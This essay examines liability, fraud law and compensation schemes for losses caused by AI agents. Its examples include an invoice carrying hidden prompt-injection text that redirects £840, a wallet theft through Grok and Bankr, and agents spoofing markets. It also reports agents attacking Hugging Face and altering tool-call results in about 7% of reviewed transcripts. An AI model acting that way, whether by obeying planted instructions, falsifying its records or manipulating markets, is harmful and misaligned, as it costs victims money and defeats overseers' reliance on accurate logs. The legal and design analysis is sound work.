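The most serious obstacle is often that courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award negligence damages for a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. The usual exceptions involve a special relationship, such as the one between an adviser and a client who relies on the advice. A developer that sells the same model to millions of customers through other companies could argue that it has no such relationship with the firm suing it.

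A claim for breach of contract avoids this problem, so the firm's best target is probably the company it pays. That company's terms may limit damages to a few months' fees, though. In the UK, a business that uses its standard terms to limit its liability to another business generally has to show the limit is reasonable. If the firm wins, the company can try to recover the money from its own suppliers under its contracts with them.

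The firm must also show that the defendant was careless. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier example of a spending cap, a list of approved payees prevented £450 of expected loss a month, and reviewing the purchases it blocked took an hour and a half. At £20 an hour, B is £30 and PL is £450, so an operator that left out the list looks careless. English judges weigh similar considerations without the formula.

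The same calculation can count against the firm. If the firm configured the agent itself and left out the list, a court could find it careless and reduce its damages. The calculation is much harder to apply to the developer, since nobody knows what it would cost to make a model resist the next attack.

#### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

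Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove the ordinary elements of the claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. The model developer could therefore argue that the thief wrote the hidden text and the firm omitted a payee check, but not that the model made its own decision.

A House Democrat has proposed draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

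#### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive seems at first to suit claims about agents. It explicitly counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

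But it would not help the firm recover the £840. Only a natural person can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data that people use only for professional purposes. Its preamble says that a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability, so a consumer whose agent paid a fake plumber could not use the directive to recover the money either. The directive might help someone whose defective agent deleted their family photographs.

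The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which in some member states can include claims for financial loss. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Claimants who lose only money must therefore rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

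### Can a thief deceive a machine?

A prosecutor would have little trouble proving that the fraudster who hid the instruction in the invoice intended to steal. But fraud traditionally requires somebody to be deceived, and nobody at the firm read the hidden text.

The UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), it is enough to submit the representation to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The offence is complete once the representation is submitted, so the fraudster would be guilty even if the agent ignored it.

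The prosecutor must still identify a false representation. An invoice in another company's name clearly qualifies. A bare instruction to pay a certain account states no fact, but it arguably implies that the supplier wants the money sent there, and the Act also covers implied representations.

Ordinary fraud under section 263 of the German Criminal Code requires a person to form a mistaken belief, so in 1986 legislators added a separate offence of computer fraud in section 263a. It punishes anyone who, seeking an unlawful gain, causes a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for example with false data or by other unauthorised interference. Unlike the British offence, the full crime requires an actual loss, although an attempt is also punishable. German courts often ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a person doing the computer's job. A bookkeeper might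 well have believed the new bank details given in the supplier's name, so the invoice would probably meet this test.

American prosecutors usually rely on the wire fraud statute, which has no special rule for machines. They must prove a scheme to defraud that involved a material misrepresentation, meaning one that could influence the recipient's decision. In two recent cryptocurrency cases, judges acquitted defendants who had taken large sums from automated systems.

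#### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform that ran on a blockchain. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to raise the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow other customers' cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said he did not intend to repay it.

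A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. On wire fraud, the judge reasoned that Eisenberg had told the platform nothing false, since the platform measured the value of his collateral automatically. The judge also found that pressing a button marked "borrow" was not a promise to repay, because the platform had no terms of service requiring repayment.

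Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare the platform's algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and note that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it. The comparison is persuasive in that few people would accept that lying to a bank's software is harmless, but it does not show what the lie was, which was the weakness the judge saw in the case. The appeal appears to be undecided.

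Subramanian's reasoning on wire fraud does not make it lawful to manipulate prices on platforms other than Mango. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court considered Mango's rules irrelevant to Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO on those platforms, and judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

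#### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from trading bots on Ethereum in April 2023. The bots were conventional programs, not language models, and made "sandwich" trades. When a bot detects a pending purchase, it buys the same token first and sells it right after that purchase goes through, profiting from the price rise the purchase causes.

The brothers turned this strategy against the bots in four steps:

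1. They submitted eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged trades around them.
2. The bots' trades went into a proposed block, a batch of transactions awaiting addition to the blockchain. A service called a relay was supposed to keep the contents secret until a validator, which approves blocks, had committed to the block by signing a summary of it.
3. The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
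4. The brothers replaced the block's transactions with their own, switching from purchases to sales, and the bots' owners were left with nearly worthless tokens.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes one trial example in which a bot exchanged $2.3 million in stablecoins for $8.25 worth of another token. People and companies bore the losses. David Yakira, whose firm ran some of the bots, told the jury that he had gone to bed with $14 million and woken up with nothing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

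The jury could not agree after three days, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. She found that the false fields could not be material because the relay never checked them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She also found that the bait transactions contained no misrepresentation. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her saying the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

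Prosecutors can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a higher court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a new trial. The Peraire-Bueno jury reached no verdict, so overturning the acquittal would require a new trial, which the Constitution's rule against double jeopardy forbids.

#### What the acquittals mean for prompt injection

Neither judge held that a machine cannot be the target of fraud. Clarke's reasoning suggests that it can be, since a false field might have been material if it had changed what the relay did. The hidden text in the £840 invoice did change the agent's actions, and the invoice falsely named a real supplier. An American prosecutor who found the fraudster would have a much stronger case than the ones against Eisenberg and the brothers.

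The theft from Grok's wallet is a harder case. The attacker's request to translate a message was not obviously false, and Bankr was built to obey posts from Grok's account. A defence lawyer could argue that the attacker only used two public services as designed. A prosecutor could answer that the resulting command falsely implied that the wallet's owner wanted the transfer. The outcome might depend on Bankr's terms of use, because both judges gave weight to the lack of terms forbidding the defendants' conduct.

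An attacker who uses only real trades, as in the thin-market example, might avoid a wire fraud conviction for the same reason as Eisenberg. A market manipulation charge would probably work better, if the token falls under the relevant law.

### When no human intended the harm

Suppose a trader tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent discovers that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal in American futures markets if the trader places the orders intending to cancel them. Here the trader never thought of it, so whether anybody has broken the law depends on the state of mind each rule requires.

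| Rule | What the authorities must prove about the person |
|---|---|
| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud |
| US ban on manipulating commodity prices | Intent to create an artificial price |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it |
| US rule against deceptive devices in commodity markets | Intent or recklessness |
| EU ban on market manipulation, non-criminal penalties | For many trades, only that they gave or were likely to give a false signal |

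Prosecutors could find intent in the design of older trading software. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld a trader's conviction for spoofing partly because the programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would use large orders to move the market. As in *Quoine*, the evidence came from the person who designed the program, who could not give such evidence if an agent learned to spoof during its work.

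Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. A person is generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and unreasonably take it. A trader who reads a report of the agent's cancelled orders, understands what it is doing and leaves it running may be reckless, and continued use could even become evidence of intent. A trader who never checks may only be careless, which is rarely enough for a serious crime. This gives traders little incentive to check what their agents do, though a court can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

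The EU avoids much of this problem because it judges many trades by their effect on the market. In those cases, a regulator can fine a firm without deciding what the agent or anyone at the firm intended. But it may also fine a firm that took every reasonable precaution.

Under a UK offence in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud for its benefit and it lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. An AI agent is not a person and can't commit the underlying fraud, so a prosecutor would still need to find a human who did.

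Legislators have begun with hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that current law makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for agents' actions, especially cybercrimes that no human intended (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

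Under the bill, as 葉 describes it, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The "should have known" standard requires only carelessness, which is unusually low for a crime that can lead to prison. The bill would not cover an agent that manipulates a market without hacking anything. Its prospects are also uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

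### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) deals more directly with agents that shop. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, describes its main requirements:

- Covered online platforms would have to let users delegate their access to an agent and could not favour their own agents over competitors'.
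- Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules.
- Agents, and in effect their providers, would have to follow users' instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, protect users' data, keep real-time records that others can audit, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not sign these duties away.
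- NIST, the US standards agency, would identify or develop standards for proving an agent's identity, what it did and what its user had allowed.

The FTC could seek penalties for violations, in some cases calculated per user. A provider certified by a recognised body would be presumed to have complied, but the FTC or another opponent could rebut that presumption with evidence.

These duties would strengthen the case against the provider whose agent bought the shirt, because the agent disobeyed a clear instruction. Liability for prompt injection is harder to decide. A provider would have to avoid foreseeable harm, and hidden instructions are foreseeable, but even a careful provider cannot stop all of them. The bill does not specify how much protection a prudent provider must supply.

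It also does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the loss when a properly identified agent does something its user did not authorise. A penalty paid to the government would not by itself return the user's money.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill expects agents to enter platforms through a separate connection and does not address agents that control a user's browser. This is a large omission, because most orders from agents on Forter's network come through shops' ordinary web pages. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, which may still change it.

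## Can victims be paid without proving fault?

A lawsuit over the £840 would probably cost more than the invoice, even if the firm could prove that somebody had been careless. Legislators, or the parties themselves, can avoid disputes over fault by deciding in advance who bears a particular kind of loss. In many countries, employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault. American rules dating from 1978 similarly limit consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments. CBA, an association of American retail banks, believes these limits gave people the confidence to switch to digital payments.

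Economists usually recommend putting such losses on the least cost avoider, which the Cato Institute defines as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm most cheaply. If that party knows it will have to pay, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, and no judge has to decide what it should have done.

### Who could have prevented the theft most cheaply?

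Suppose 10,000 firms rent the same agent from one provider, which also runs it. If nobody takes extra precautions, fake invoices cost 100 of these firms £840 each per year, or £84,000 in total. The firms, the provider and the bank could each add a precaution. All the figures are invented.

| Who acts | Precaution | Annual cost | Thefts that still happen | Cost plus remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
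| Nobody | None | £0 | 100 | £84,000 |
| The firms | Each keeps its own list of approved payees, at £20 a firm | £200,000 | 10 | £208,400 |
| The agent provider | Builds a payee check into the agent | £30,000 | 20 | £46,800 |
| The bank | Reviews first payments to new accounts | £120,000 | 40 | £153,600 |

The provider can prevent these thefts at the lowest cost because it does the work once for all its customers. If it had to refund every theft, adding the check would cut its annual costs from £84,000 to £46,800.

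Negligence law would also encourage the provider to add the check, which costs £30,000 and prevents £67,200 of losses. But the remaining 20 victims could not then win a negligence claim against the provider, because it would not have been careless. Under strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm without proof of carelessness, they would receive £16,800 in total.

Small changes can alter the ranking. If the agent already had a payee list and each firm needed only £2 of staff time to switch it on, the firms' total would fall to £28,400 and they would be the cheapest avoiders. A provider could therefore shift the loss to its customers by adding a setting that few of them use.

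Commentators disagree about who can usually prevent the harm at the least expense. An article in Lawfare favours the developer, which chooses the training and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. The Cato Institute, discussing AI users who break securities laws, considers the companies supplying the tools unlikely to be in that position. The two views are compatible, because a user who breaks the law can stop, while a user whose agent reads a hidden sentence may never see it.

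Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that the test misleads courts about AI. The person closest to the harm, such as a doctor or loan officer, looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the system. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system. In the invoice case that might be the provider, because it may see the same hidden text in a hundred mailboxes, while each firm sees only one theft.

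### Liability caps in developers' terms

Leading developers limit their liability in their business terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap applies even to claims for negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 also sets a cap based on 12 months of fees, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It accepts no liability for beta services. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the agreement, shows the cap still in place in the version dated 1 January 2026.

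A customer must still prove its claim to recover any money, even an amount below the cap. Suppose the agent provider in the example pays its model developer £50,000 a year and has refunded the full £84,000 to its customers. Even if it proved the model was defective, the cap would leave it at least £34,000 short.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its Dots agents responsible for transactions the agents make on their behalf. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that courts may not enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users, for example if a court finds the terms grossly unfair.

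### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that providers deposit money in advance and lose some of it whenever an agent breaks a promise. Despite the name, the scheme has no insurer and no premium. It works in five steps:

1. The provider writes a promise as a rule that software can check, such as "pay only these merchants, and no more than this sum at a time". It also fixes the compensation for a breach.
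2. The provider puts money into an escrow contract, a blockchain program that holds it. The contract also stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the provider cannot quietly change them.
3. While the agent works, recording software logs each tool call, its result and any approval from the user. It signs a hash of the log before and after each call and sends it to the user. The provider keeps the full log and regularly publishes hashes of it on the blockchain.
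4. A user who finds a breach files a claim and pays a bond. The provider then has three days to give the log to an independent verifier.
5. The verifier compares the log with the hashes, applies the rule and reports the result. The escrow contract then pays automatically.

The user wins if the provider withholds the log or supplies an altered one. Normally, victims have to get the evidence from the company they accuse. In one live test, the researchers deleted a forbidden action from the provider's log before publishing the log's hash on the blockchain. The user's claim succeeded only when the user had kept a signed hash.

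#### The £840 claim

Suppose the provider promises that the firm's agent will pay only its 12 approved suppliers, and never more than £1,000 at a time. The provider deposits £2,000 and sets the compensation at £1,000. (The prototype holds ether, not pounds.) After the agent sends £840 to the thief, the firm files a claim and posts a £20 bond.

The escrow contract sets aside £1,000 of the deposit. The verifier finds that the log matches the hashes and that the thief's account is not on the list. The firm receives:

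£1,000 + £20 = £1,020

The £20 is the firm's own bond, so the firm ends up £160 better off than if the theft had never happened. If the payee had been on the list, the £1,000 would have returned to the deposit and the provider would have kept the bond. The firm would also win if the invoice had contained only a false statement, because how the fraudster persuaded the agent makes no difference.

In other cases the compensation would fall short. The scheme pays only once per promise in each session, so if the agent paid the thief three times in one session, the firm would lose £2,520 and receive £1,000. If the thefts happened in three separate sessions, the deposit would cover two claims and the third would go unpaid until somebody added money. Adding a thirteenth supplier would require a new promise with its own deposit, and the old deposit would stay locked for at least 30 days after the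 provider retired the old promise.

#### How many violations the rules detected

Hua and colleagues applied such rules to recorded runs from three benchmarks. They then improved the records in two of the benchmarks, for example by making the agent request approval through a tool that stored the user's answer as data.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with better records |
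|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (successful prompt injections) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not retested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench (office tasks) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The 79.8% assumes the AgentDojo result would stay the same. AgentDojo is the closest to payment fraud because its attackers try to redirect money or obtain private data. But its detection rate may be optimistic, since at least one rule banned the exact phishing link the attack used, which a real provider would not know in advance.

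Three language models labeled the other two benchmarks by vote. People checked 30 of the office runs and found five violations, only one of which the models had caught.

The rules also flagged violations in 6.7% of the 298 runs that had none, or 7.4% with the better records. In 15 of the 22 false alarms with better records, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, which the rule did not check. One user had given the agent his wife's address and asked it to email her hotel details. With a payment agent, an owner could type in a new plumber's details, have the agent pay the plumber, and then claim £1,000. If 7.4% of honest sessions led to such a payout, the provider would pay an average of £74 per session, far too much for most services. The provider would need to record approvals as data before making the promise.

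Under the scheme, recording a session costs less than one US cent in blockchain fees and adds less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call.

#### Honest recording and provoked violations

The scheme depends on the provider installing the recording software, unmodified, everywhere the agent can act. As with other tamper-evident logs, the hashes cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was recorded. A provider could also evade the rules by sending payments through a second agent that nobody records.

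The agent must be unable to alter the recording software or invent approvals. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which METR and Redwood Research found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The verifier must also be honest, although cryptographic proofs could eventually replace it.

A user could provoke a violation to collect the payout. For example, a firm's owner could plant a prompt injection that makes the agent pay an accomplice, who returns the £840. The whole £1,000 is then profit. The bond does not deter this, because the user gets it back. The researchers accept the risk and argue that an agent should keep its promises even when its own user attacks it. That is reasonable for a list of payees, but software that can check a payee after a payment can usually check it beforehand. The deposit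 is therefore most useful when the earlier check is missing or broken.

A provider could also cheat by provoking violations in its own sessions and draining the deposit before its customers file claims. This would be visible on the blockchain and damage the provider's reputation, but the customers could still go unpaid.

Hua and colleagues suggest that a payment rule could have detected both the Grok and Bankr theft and Lobstar Wilde's mistake. But detection alone would not have compensated anyone. Pash ran Lobstar Wilde, so he would have been claiming his own deposit, and it is unclear who could have claimed for Grok's wallet.

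### Strict liability, insurance and collateral

Under strict liability for operators, a victim would have to prove that the agent caused the loss, but not that the operator was careless. Existing product liability rules do not impose strict liability for purely financial losses, so this would need new legislation. The victim would still get nothing from an operator that was bankrupt or could not be found, and a firm that lost money through an agent it operated itself would have nobody else to claim from.

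Insurance could pay even when the operator has no money. But liability insurance pays only if the insured company is legally responsible, so the firm that lost £840 would still have to establish a claim against the provider. The firm could instead insure its own losses regardless of fault. Many commercial crime policies cover transfers that fraudsters trick employees into making. An insurer might argue that an agent is not an employee, much as the bank might argue that a payment made by a deceived agent does not qualify for reimbursement.

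Insurers have begun to exclude AI from other policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions written by ISO, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. They remove general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the new general liability exclusion is optional. The exclusion would matter little for the £840, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses.

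A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter more. It removes claims involving the use or development of AI from errors and omissions insurance, which might otherwise protect a provider whose customers sue it. According to the law firm Fenwick, such policies used to cover AI losses without mentioning them, and insurers are now more likely to add exclusions than explicit coverage.

As of July, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse the business altogether. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, thought others might cover AI for a higher premium.

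Collateral makes the money available before anything goes wrong. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system that attaches collateral to each action, with terms for repairing any damage and a limit on compensation for the remaining loss. If the bank recovered £200 of the stolen £840, the remaining loss would be £640. Hua and colleagues point out that Recourse needs separate recording and repair software for each tool, whereas their own system works with many tools at once.

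An agent that owns no assets could stake its reputation instead, as *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes. But victims would not get their money back when the agent lost its reputation. A discredited agent might also return under a new identity, since Xu wants agents to be able to create identities without anyone's permission.

Collateral ties up a lot of money. To guarantee £840 to each of 10,000 firms, a provider would have to lock up £8.4 million, although expected losses are only £84,000 a year. An insurer could hold much less, because few customers normally claim in the same year. However, an invoice that fools one firm's agent may fool every copy of it, so an insurer would have to be able to pay thousands of claims at once.

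| Arrangement | What the firm must show | When it may get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the operator | The agent caused the loss | The operator cannot pay, or is the firm itself |
| The firm's own insurance | The policy covers the loss | An exclusion or a narrow definition applies |
| The provider's deposit | The agent broke a promise that software can check | The deposit is empty, or the promise does not cover the loss |

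### Objections to automatic compensation

A firm that expects a full refund has less reason to check its payees. The rule could make the firm bear the first £100 of each loss, or refuse compensation if it had switched off the provider's check. But each condition about the firm's conduct gives the parties something new to argue about, which brings back some of the cost the rule was meant to avoid.

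Prices would also rise. In the earlier example, the provider would have to charge each firm an extra £4.68 a year to cover its £46,800. That is less than the £8.40 each firm loses on average without the check. Firms that already check their payees would partly be paying for other firms' thefts, although the provider could offer them a discount.

Liability might also discourage useful research. In an economic model by Chen et al., making AI companies liable for more than the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even if research suffers. This result applies to ordinary losses, while regulation may work better for extreme risks, according to the model.

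The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law for harms from foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on. Negligence law is flexible, which helps when new technology causes unfamiliar physical injuries, which are Ramakrishnan's main concern. That flexibility helps less with an £840 theft, because proving carelessness can cost more than the amount stolen.

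Many complaints cannot be reduced to a rule. Software can check whether an agent paid an approved merchant, but not whether it should have believed what that merchant claimed. Hua and colleagues leave such judgements out of their scheme. Recourse sorts losses into those that software can settle, those that need an arbitrator and those it excludes, so simple claims need not wait for difficult ones. In either system the provider chooses what to promise and has an incentive to promise only what its agent rarely gets wrong.
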